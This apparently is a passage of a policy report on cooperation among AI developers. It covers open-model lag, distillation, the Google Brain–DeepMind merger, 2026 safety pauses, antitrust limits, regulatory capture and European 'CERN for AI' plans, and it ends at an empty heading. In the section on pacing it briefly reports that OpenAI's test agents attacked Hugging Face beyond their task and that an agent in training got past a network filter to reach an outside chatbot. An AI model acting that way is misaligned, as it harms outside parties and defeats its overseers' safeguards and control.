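Combining improvements from many sites is also hard. Computers in one data centre exchange results constantly during training, which would be too slow over ordinary internet links. In 2023 DeepMind published one solution, in which each site trains alone for many steps before the sites average their changes. In 2024 the American company Prime Intellect and its partners used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1 across three continents. The method worked, but INTELLECT-1 had only 10 billion parameters and scored 100. Meta's slightly smaller Llama 3.1 8B, released four months earlier, scored 115 after training on about 15 times as much text.

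### Open models from competing companies

Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, according to Epoch AI. Most leading open-weight models come from rival companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, which publish their models but build them separately and compete for customers. Such figures are therefore weak evidence that cooperation can nearly keep up, though people sometimes cite them for that purpose.

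| Model | Developer | Release | Score | Leader's score then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 2 15B | Hugging Face, ServiceNow, Nvidia and the BigCode project | February 2024 | 104 | 126 |
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect, Hugging Face and Arcee AI | November 2024 | 100 | 137 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | DeepSeek | September 2025 | 145 | 150 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 157 | 162 |

The first two models were joint efforts, and neither was meant to take the lead. StarCoder 2 specialised in programming, which probably lowered its score.

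The four-month estimate of the open-weight lag is generous to open models. It counts an open model as caught up once the data no longer clearly show that the closed model is better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. Developers of open models also seem to tune them more heavily to public tests, and companies sometimes keep their best closed models private. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning.

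Even so, competing companies have kept open models within months of the leading ones. DeepSeek estimated that its own V4 was three to six months behind, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. A technology executive told Axios that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine work (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026).

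The supply of open models depends on the decisions of a few companies. Meta promoted open models in 2024 but did not release the weights of Muse Spark, its main model of April 2026. The Chinese company Baidu moved from closed to open models after DeepSeek's success. A public project could promise to keep publishing its models, which may matter to users even if those models are a little worse.

### How knowledge passes between rivals

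AI companies learn a great deal from each other without agreeing to cooperate. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built GPT on it. Researchers also take methods with them when they change jobs. Just knowing that something is possible can also help. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 four months after OpenAI released its first one, and academics had similarly come close to matching AlphaFold 2 within months.

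Publishing a model's weights gives other developers more than a paper does, because they can continue training the model. Developers can also learn from a rival's closed model by training on its answers, a method called *distillation*. DeepSeek used answers from its R1 model to train smaller versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from its competitor Alibaba. On a mathematics test, R1 scored 97%, and a distilled model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 84%. On difficult science questions, the small model scored 34%, compared with 72% for R1. Distillation seems to transfer some skills much better than broad knowledge.

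Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on answers from its Claude models. *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, far more than the 4 billion or so that can be enough to distil R1. It concludes that distillation might let a company reach similar results with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. Other kinds of copying give followers less of an advantage, because leaders can also read the followers' papers and hire their staff. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, which would account for much of a four-month lag.

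The leading companies now publish less. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and methods, citing competition and safety. It later hid its reasoning models' full chains of thought from users, partly to make the models harder to copy. According to press reports in 2025, Google's researchers had to wait six months before publishing strategically important work on generative AI. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's terms, the companies are trying to reduce the spillover.

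A joint project that publishes everything gives the leading companies its ideas and gets fewer back. It may also be unable to use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The big companies' terms forbid customers to train competing models this way, and a public body would find it harder than a start-up to ignore those terms.

### Google merges its two laboratories

The nearest thing to a merger of leading AI laboratories took place inside Google, which bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014 and let it work largely apart from Google Brain, its own research group in California. Both groups built large language models and competed for staff and computing power. Less than a week after DeepMind advised training models on about 20 tokens per parameter, Google Brain presented PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on fewer than 1.5 tokens for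 each. Google Brain evidently did not put DeepMind's finding to use in time, even though Google owned both groups.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google seemed to be behind in a technology it had largely invented. In April 2023 it merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. Google said that combining the two groups' talent and computing power would speed up progress.

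The groups had different software and habits, and according to press accounts, some Brain researchers disliked having less freedom to choose their projects. The first joint models, called Gemini, appeared in December 2023, but the largest version wasn't available to the public until February 2024. That month Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people because it had produced historically inaccurate ones.

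| Google model | Release | Score | Best rival's score then |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L | May 2023 | 115 | 126 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 127 | 129 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 145 | 143 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153 | 150 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | 157 | 162 |

Google closed most of the gap within about a year of the merger, and later took the lead twice, for two to three weeks each time. In September 2026 it was behind again, though the last row may understate what Google had in its laboratory, because Flash is its cheaper line. A separate index from Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic and OpenAI first and Meta third at the time. Google soon announced Gemini 4 Carbon. According to Zvi in *AI #192*, it topped a new version of that index before the public could use the model.

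The merger may well have helped, since it stopped two teams from competing for the same chips. But Google was also spending much more on computing power, and in 2024 it paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to help lead Gemini. Reasoning methods were spreading through the industry at the same time. Elon Musk's company xAI, founded in 2023, came within a point of the leader by July 2025 without merging with another laboratory. Nobody knows how Google Brain and DeepMind would have done separately with the same extra money.

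A merger of rival companies would be harder. Google could order its two groups to combine, but OpenAI and Anthropic would have to agree on a price and a leader, and persuade antitrust authorities to allow the merger.

### Money, compute, staff or organisation?

*Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that compute matters most. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Most of a company's compute goes into experiments, so comparing only final training runs understates a rich laboratory's advantage. Companies with enough money may still be unable to buy chips. According to Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, DeepSeek's chief executive said in 2024 that his company's problem was the American ban on exports of advanced chips, not a lack of money.

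But despite a tenfold disadvantage in compute, the Chinese companies' models have trailed American ones by an average of only seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The joint models in the tables above were much further behind, and Apertus probably was too. More compute does not guarantee the lead. By rough estimates, xAI used over seven times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored 3 points higher.

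The number of people does not explain the gap. Mistral, a French start-up a few months old with far fewer people than BigScience, released a 7-billion-parameter model in September 2023. It scored 112, the same as the 180-billion-parameter Falcon that an Abu Dhabi state institute released that month. Mistral's founders had gained their experience at Meta and DeepMind, and Teven Le Scao, the first author of the BLOOM paper, later joined them. Experienced people working full time on one model seem to achieve more than a large number of part-time contributors.

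BigScience had 30 working groups but went from its first meetings to a finished model in about 14 months, so slow decisions are not an obvious cause either. Its greater weakness was having only one attempt. The leading companies train a new model every few months, and the same teams correct the mistakes of the last one. They also do a lot of work after the initial training, especially on reasoning, which a project with a single grant for supercomputer time can easily neglect.

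Money explains much of this, because it pays for permanent staff and repeated attempts as well as chips. A joint project with a permanent full-time team and about as much compute as the leading companies might do far better than BLOOM or Apertus, but nobody has tried one. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, thinks that no middle-sized country could afford it alone and that governments would have to pay, since private investors in these countries could not. He also expects the United States to try to get members to leave by pressuring them or offering them better terms. To counter this, he suggests that members commit most of the money, staff and infrastructure in advance, which he admits would be politically difficult.

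## Rival AI companies coordinating on safety and pace

OpenAI and Anthropic have both made promises about safety or pace that depend on what their rivals do. In 2026, each stopped part of its work for weeks at a time. They acted alone because the leading companies have announced no binding agreement on pace.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that if a careful rival came close to AGI first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). The charter suggests that this might apply once the rival has a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

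Keeping the promise in OpenAI's charter would turn the race into something like a pooled project just as it became most dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a merger of the two front-runners makes the winner more careful, because it lengthens the lead. But the charter covers only a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" rival, and OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival qualified. It would also be hard to tell which company was closest to AGI when the lead keeps passing between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's November 2026 statement on superintelligence does not mention the promise.

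Anthropic promised in its 2023 safety policy to pause training if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

The reason for the change is that a company that stops while level with its rivals may hand the lead to a less careful one. But if every company pauses only when it has a significant lead, and they are all roughly level, nobody pauses. Significant leads are rare, since the top model on Epoch AI's index has typically kept its place for only about seven weeks.

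Anthropic also offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses this as a pledge Anthropic will never have to keep, because at least one rival will always refuse. The condition protects Anthropic from being the only careful company, which is one of the disadvantages in Askell and colleagues' analysis. The offer can work only if the companies can check on each other.

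### From an open letter to a White House accord

In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter about "pacing" AI. Mowshowitz collected reactions to it in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Daniel Eth, who writes about AI safety, compared pausing AI to braking a car, and pacing it to leaving the brakes working and not attaching a rocket engine that nobody can turn off. Another commenter liked the idea but did not know how anyone would measure the speed limit.

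That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the company Hugging Face, though this was not part of their task. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower progress because of the attack and the growing use of AI to build better AI, known as *recursive self-improvement*. He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend.

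The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the co-founder's plan. Each company would let outside evaluators work on its premises with much the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI progresses, with help from governments. The United States would also seek an understanding with China, while keeping advanced chips from it.

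Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day to do likewise, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "race to the top". One way it works, he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is that when a recruit picks Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

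This lets good practices spread without any agreement between rivals, but Amodei admits that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore pushes its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He also thinks the standards at the "top" are still far too low.

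OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that by mid-September the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press (2026). The accord is voluntary, and these measures concern how each company supervises itself.

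### What the companies stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic first paused in August, after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe these pauses. OpenAI stopped work again in September after an agent in training got past a network filter and put questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India (2026). Amodei announced Anthropic's second pause on 30 November.

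| Pause | What stopped | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August | The launch of GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September |
| Anthropic, August | External cyber evaluations and some riskier kinds of training | Several weeks | The release of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
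| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | OpenAI set no end date | Work on less capable models |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller experiments and product releases |

*Pretraining* is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* (Daily Sabah) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and is moving over 100 more. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

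Anthropic continued much of its other work. Amodei acknowledges that smaller research projects went on and will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November but is holding back the general release of some newer models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by stopping for six weeks. But the best score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, which is only about 1.6 points in six weeks. Six weeks is also between 6% and 12% of the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September.

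Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examine internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks did before.

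METR's estimate is an outside check on Anthropic's speed, though it relies on data Anthropic provided. Nobody outside the company has checked the delay in the same way. Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic knew the original start date and only Anthropic will decide when its safeguards are good enough. The best evidence for the delay is Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October, which already disclosed a postponement of "more than a month". Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus could bring legal penalties.

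It is harder to establish how much such delays hurt a company's competitive position. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published a few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, write that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but give no figure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra still matched Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index that autumn. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably lost a good part of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June, but this is also the company's own estimate.

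Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei described the delay, but index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is only weak evidence that the delay did not alarm investors.

Google apparently did not slow down in response. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Companies can release models they trained months earlier, so these releases do not prove that Google kept training at full speed. But they give Anthropic and OpenAI no sign that Google is matching their restraint. Altman and Brockman complain that they make important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

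### Who would set the limit?

On 30 November both companies moved from describing their own restraint to proposing rules for everyone. Earlier proposals relied more on companies supervising themselves.

| Proposal | Who would set the limit | What it would be based on | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 12 September | Companies in democracies, with help from governments | Common safety standards and the rate of progress | Evaluators in each company would report failures, and laws could follow |
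| White House accord, 29 September | Each company | Its own controls, with an outside auditor | Nobody has legal power to do so |
| Amodei, 30 November | Congress and a regulator | Capability thresholds, and a wait before a new model helps build the next | The regulator, which could block a model |
| Altman and Brockman, 30 November | Developers, through shared standards | Perplexity and other tests, plus how well people can monitor a model | They name nobody |

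Amodei now wants a federal law with five parts. Developers would assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally, and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the model. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, much as supervisors work inside banks. The last two parts concern pace.

One is a waiting period in which a model much more capable than earlier ones could not be used to build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, and the regulator could extend this. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction, because it prevents each generation of AI from immediately speeding up work on the next. A 90-day wait allows at most about four such generations a year, compared with 26 under the 14-day rule, but it does not limit how much better each generation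 can be.

Safety research would be exempt, but it will be hard to separate from other research. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it safer, but it also makes it a better research assistant. Under Anthropic's rule, the company itself decides which work counts as safety research.

The other part would slow the most capable models directly. Amodei considers limiting the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities, but he prefers to forbid training or deployment beyond set capability thresholds until safeguards catch up. A computing limit is easier to check, but it loosens over time as developers learn to get more from the same chips. A capability threshold avoids this problem if someone can measure capability well.

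OpenAI proposes *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text, as the main measure. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing between four equally likely options, so lower is better. Before going beyond the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor what its models are doing.

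Different laboratories calculate perplexity in different ways, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged. Suppose two models each give a short passage a probability of 1 in 4,096. If the first divides the passage into six pieces, its perplexity is 4, because 4⁶ is 4,096. If the second divides it into four pieces, its perplexity is 8, because 8⁴ is also 4,096. The models predict the passage equally well but get different scores. Regulators could fix this by requiring laboratories to use the same text and calculate perplexity per character. A bigger difficulty is that a model can become much better at reasoning or using tools without predicting ordinary text any better, which is presumably why OpenAI wants to use other tests too.

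Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The proposal is less specific about enforcement than the one he made with Brockman and Sutskever in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They suggested that developers might agree to limit the yearly growth of AI capability, with backing from an international authority that could carry out inspections. They also thought that stopping superintelligence altogether would require something like global surveillance.

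If nobody enforces the standard, a company that breaks it gains time on those that keep it. Altman and Brockman want shared standards so that careful companies do not fall behind, but a standard protects those companies only if others follow it too. Amodei's plan deals with this better, but it depends on Congress, which has not passed such a law, and on a president who has been sceptical about slowing down. An American law would also leave Chinese developers free to continue. Amodei estimates that they are 6 to 12 months behind and would try to keep them there with tighter controls on chips, but a long American slowdown could use up that lead.

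### Why warnings are easier to share than delays

Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on, even when they mean well. In 2014 the agencies that enforce it, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. If one AI company finds a trick that makes models help with hacking, it can describe the trick to its rivals. The rivals can then each fix their own products and still compete on price, quality and timing.

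An agreement to delay the next model takes something away from customers. If three companies each plan to release a better model in March and all agree to wait until September, customers go without the better models for six months, and none of the companies has to worry that another will win those customers first. Companies that wanted to protect the profits from their old models might make the same agreement.

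Mondaq warns that the 2014 statement may not cover agreements about capabilities, training budgets or release dates. Each company is free to slow its own work, but a joint slowdown is more likely to raise antitrust concerns. Lawfare says a coordinated pause is perhaps the industry's most valuable safety measure, but also the form of cooperation most likely to raise such concerns.

Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Safety does not easily count as a benefit to competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to compete for work on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the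 Court rejected that defence. Companies that agreed to delay a dangerous model might have to show that the delay helped competition, for example by making customers more willing to trust AI.

Officials have mostly replied that the companies do not need special treatment. Mondaq reports their views:

- Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for safety cooperation. He mentioned the 2014 statement and said that any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting.
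- Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it could protect the leading companies from newcomers.
- Lina Khan, who led the FTC before him, argued that existing laws can already deal with dangerous products and contain no exception for AI.
- Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Antitrust Division, said that companies can make their products safe without coordinating, and that the law does not forbid genuine cooperation on safety.

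The companies disagree about how much government help they need to coordinate. Amodei wrote in September that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will require government support. Three days later, Lehane said that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. They may have meant different kinds of coordination, since joint testing is much easier to defend under antitrust law than a joint limit on progress. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

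In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust specialists whether an agreement to slow new AI capabilities should get special protection under antitrust law. Most opposed an exemption. The most common view was that the law can distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a cartel, but that official guidance would help. One specialist noted that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that kept competitors out.

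Guidance could be a general statement, like the one on cyber threats, or a *business review letter*, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a particular plan. Another Lawfare article suggests that the agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Such promises bind only the agencies, so a customer or rival could still sue for three times its losses, although a court might take the guidance into account. The 1984 research Act reduces that risk for joint research but was not written for pauses.

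A law requiring every company to wait would avoid most of these difficulties, because the companies would not need to agree on anything with each other. This is an advantage of Amodei's November plan over the coordination between companies that he suggested in September. The plan also leaves the decision about how long to wait to people who do not sell AI.

### The charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* happens when companies shape rules to serve themselves at the public's expense. In 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this, saying it was using fear to win rules that would hurt its competitors. In August 2026 he attacked the idea of an AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for their queues. He argued that new models would wait in line for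 approval while China's developers carried on. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

Rules can favour big companies. If testing and legal advice cost $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.1% of it on them, while one with $500 million spends 10%. A law that covers only frontier models spares most small companies this expense. But Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that such a law would still let today's leaders write the rules and shut out later competitors. He adds that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length without mentioning how to control the officials who could switch it off.

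The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is what capture looks like. He argues that capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, when the public has stopped paying attention, whereas people are arguing about AI rules openly and mostly distrust the industry. His argument is weaker for the drafting of bills, which often happens in private. In October 2026 a draft that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked, and one of the company's senior lobbyists promised to revise it. One point in dispute was whether federal rules would override state laws.

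Amodei's November proposals would give Anthropic less protection than critics might expect. Federal rules would set a minimum, and states could go further in most areas. A company that followed the rules could still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. An incumbent that mainly wanted protection would probably ask instead for a single national standard and immunity for companies that met it. However, these are principles for a law that hasn't passed, and lobbyists may accept a weaker final text.

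Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares some of Sacks's suspicion but draws a different conclusion. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, and points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for restraint. He sees this as a reason not to let the AI industry police itself. On this view, a private agreement on pace between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be worse than regulation, because the companies with the most to gain would write the rules and decide whether they had kept them.

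## Shared public laboratories: "CERN for AI" and Europe's joint lab

Governments can build AI themselves as well as regulate the companies that build it. For about a decade, people have called for several states to do this together in a "CERN for AI". On 2 December 2026, seven European states launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which plans a shared non-profit laboratory. The initiative has a small fraction of the money that one detailed European proposal asked for, and most of its planned research goes beyond chatbots.

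### One name for several plans

In 2017 the psychologist Gary Marcus proposed an international AI research programme modelled on CERN, because he thought companies were too focused on short-term results and university groups were too small. In 2023 LAION, a German non-profit that publishes training data, called mostly for equipment, namely a public supercomputer with about 100,000 AI chips on which researchers could train open models.

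Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the OpenAI paper on cooperation with Askell and Hadfield, has used the name "CERN for AI" for a single civilian project that would pool the resources of many countries and companies. Researchers at Oxford have drawn up a blueprint for a partnership of countries that cannot match the United States or China on their own. If the leading companies joined Brundage's project, fewer of them would be left to race. The Oxford partnership would instead add a competitor, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a newcomer that gets close to the leader makes the race more dangerous.

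Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, initially proposed a CERN-like institution for AI research. In February 2025, she described a partnership to build "AI gigafactories" as "akin to a CERN for AI" (European Commission, 2025). Gigafactories are large data centres where companies, universities and public bodies can train models. CERN's users share a machine to study the same physics, but a gigafactory's users may be competitors working on separate products, so the gigafactories would pool equipment but not research.

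ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches InvestAI initiative* (2025) describes the original plan as four gigafactories with about 100,000 chips each. By July 2026 the plan was for up to seven, according to Antena 3's *UE a lansat finanțarea de 30 de miliarde de euro pentru șapte*. Four would have 25,000 to 75,000 chips each and three would have 40,000 to 100,000 each, or 220,000 to 600,000 in total. Avcioglu (2026), in *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories*, reports that the EU and national governments would pay up to €10 billion and expect at least €20 billion from private investors. The Commission plans to choose the winners in early 2027, and the sites should open within 18 months after the contracts are signed.

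Much of this money is uncertain. The gigafactories are part of InvestAI, a plan to raise €150 billion from private investors and €50 billion from public funds. A spokesperson for the industry association DigitalEurope told Science|Business that none of the public money was new. When Communications of the ACM asked about the private money, a spokeswoman for the investors said they "stand ready to activate €150 billion" and gave no further details. Antena 3 reports that by July 2026 the Commission had set aside €1 billion for the gigafactories and hoped for another €4 billion from a budget that governments were still negotiating.

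RAND found no consistent view of what a CERN for AI should be or do. It proposes assessing its five concepts for such a laboratory with *Porter's five forces*, a business strategy checklist that covers the strength of existing competitors, how easily new ones can enter, the available substitutes, and the bargaining power of suppliers and customers. For a shared laboratory that trains large models, suppliers and substitutes look like the biggest problems. A few American companies design most of the advanced AI chips it could buy, and its users could download open-weight models that are only months behind the leading ones. A laboratory that studied how to make models safe would face less competition and could use the open models in its research.

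### A €30 billion design

Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) set out a much fuller plan in *Building CERN for AI*, written for the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank. The proposed institution would build trustworthy general-purpose AI. It would study how models work and why they fail, turn promising methods into large systems, develop applications and improve hardware. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that it would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years. The EU, member countries and companies would provide most of the money, and the institution could also earn income from licences and renting out its computers.

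That is €10–12 billion a year, which is large for public research but small compared with the AI industry's spending. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. Petropoulos and colleagues reply that the richest developer will not necessarily win, citing DeepSeek, which succeeded with far less money. But DeepSeek is a company with a permanent team, and no joint project has done as well.

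They also doubt that expanding Europe's existing programmes would be enough. The EU has 19 "AI factories", according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*. These give researchers and start-ups access to supercomputers. Petropoulos and colleagues consider the factories useful but too small and scattered to develop frontier models, and point out that the factories have no research strategy of their own.

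The CFG institution would organise its research in two tracks. In the first, programme directors would have wide freedom to fund teams in universities and companies, much as DARPA does in the United States. In the second, the institution's own staff would work closely together on research that needs security or a quick exchange of ideas. For example, a director might pay five university groups to try different ways of detecting deceptive answers from a model. The in-house team could then test the two best methods on a large model that the institution did not want to share.

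Under this structure, a director can stop funding a method that fails without closing a laboratory or dismissing its staff. This could avoid the mistake of Japan's Fifth Generation project, which committed to logic programming for a decade. The structure also differs from that of CERN, whose treaty requires it to publish its results. An AI laboratory that published everything could help people misuse its most capable models.

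The first members would be the countries of the European Economic Area and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. More countries could join later at lower levels of access, to protect sensitive technology. A board of members' representatives would guard the mission, and two boards of independent experts would advise on whether the research still served that mission and on scaling up and releasing models. The member countries would keep final control.

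Petropoulos and colleagues favour setting up the lab as a *joint undertaking*, a legal form that the EU can use for research bodies. They think it would be accountable to the public and still flexible enough to work like a start-up. Europe's fusion projects suggest that this form allows a project to move fast but does not guarantee it. JET, which kept up with its national rivals, was a joint undertaking, but so is the agency that buys Europe's parts for ITER.

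### The European Future AI Initiative

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched EFAI with the European Commission. The Élysée's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), describes it as a way to combine public computing capacity with private investment.

Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* gives the fullest account. The seven states are preparing a consortium, open to other states, that will pool their computing capacity and own the laboratory. The laboratory will be a non-profit European company that will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. An advisory committee will help choose the director and the first research topics. Its members include Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck network in Germany and, according to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej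 szarży*, Piotr Sankowski of the Polish institute IDEAS.

Separating ownership from research could protect the laboratory from the political bargaining that slowed ITER. This protection would depend largely on whether a majority of the consortium's members can pass a budget, as at CERN.

The founders put EFAI's initial resources at more than €1 billion. The private partners have promised €800 million of this over five years. They include AMD, an American chip designer, and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group. Their contribution includes money, computing time and help from engineers, but the founders have not said how much of it is cash. If half is cash, that is €80 million a year. At the salaries Epoch AI estimates for junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, this would pay about 260 people, many more than Mistral had in its early months, but leave nothing for other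 costs.

The states are also studying whether to provide 100 million hours of processor time a year for five years. If an hour is worth €2, this would be worth €200 million a year, or €1 billion in all. Adding the companies' €800 million would bring the total to €1.8 billion, so the founders may have left some of the public computing out of their lower figure or valued it at less than €2 an hour. Even €1.8 billion is only €360 million a year, or 3–4% of what Petropoulos and colleagues proposed.

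| | CFG design | EFAI | AI gigafactories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | €30–35 billion over three years | More than €1 billion, partly in kind | Up to €10 billion public, at least €20 billion private |
| Main purpose | Trustworthy general-purpose AI | Research with distant commercial uses | Computing for many separate users |
| Who would run it | An institution that member countries control | A non-profit company that a consortium of states owns | Groups led by industry |
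| Status in December 2026 | Proposal | Operations planned for the second quarter of 2027 | Awards expected in early 2027 |

News reports differ about the laboratory's purpose. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes joint work on frontier models to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) calls it a collaboration to foster new European start-ups. Libnanews lists research on learning methods, simulation, tools for scientists and *world models*, which predict how a physical scene will change after an action, such as whether a glass will fall if a robot pulls the tablecloth.

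The founders favour open science but also want the results to lead to new companies, and these aims can conflict. They have not chosen licences for the laboratory's models. If the laboratory publishes everything, established companies can use its ideas as easily as start-ups can. If it gives start-ups exclusive rights, other researchers may lose access, as happened for a time with Celera's genes.

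### What 100 million hours can do

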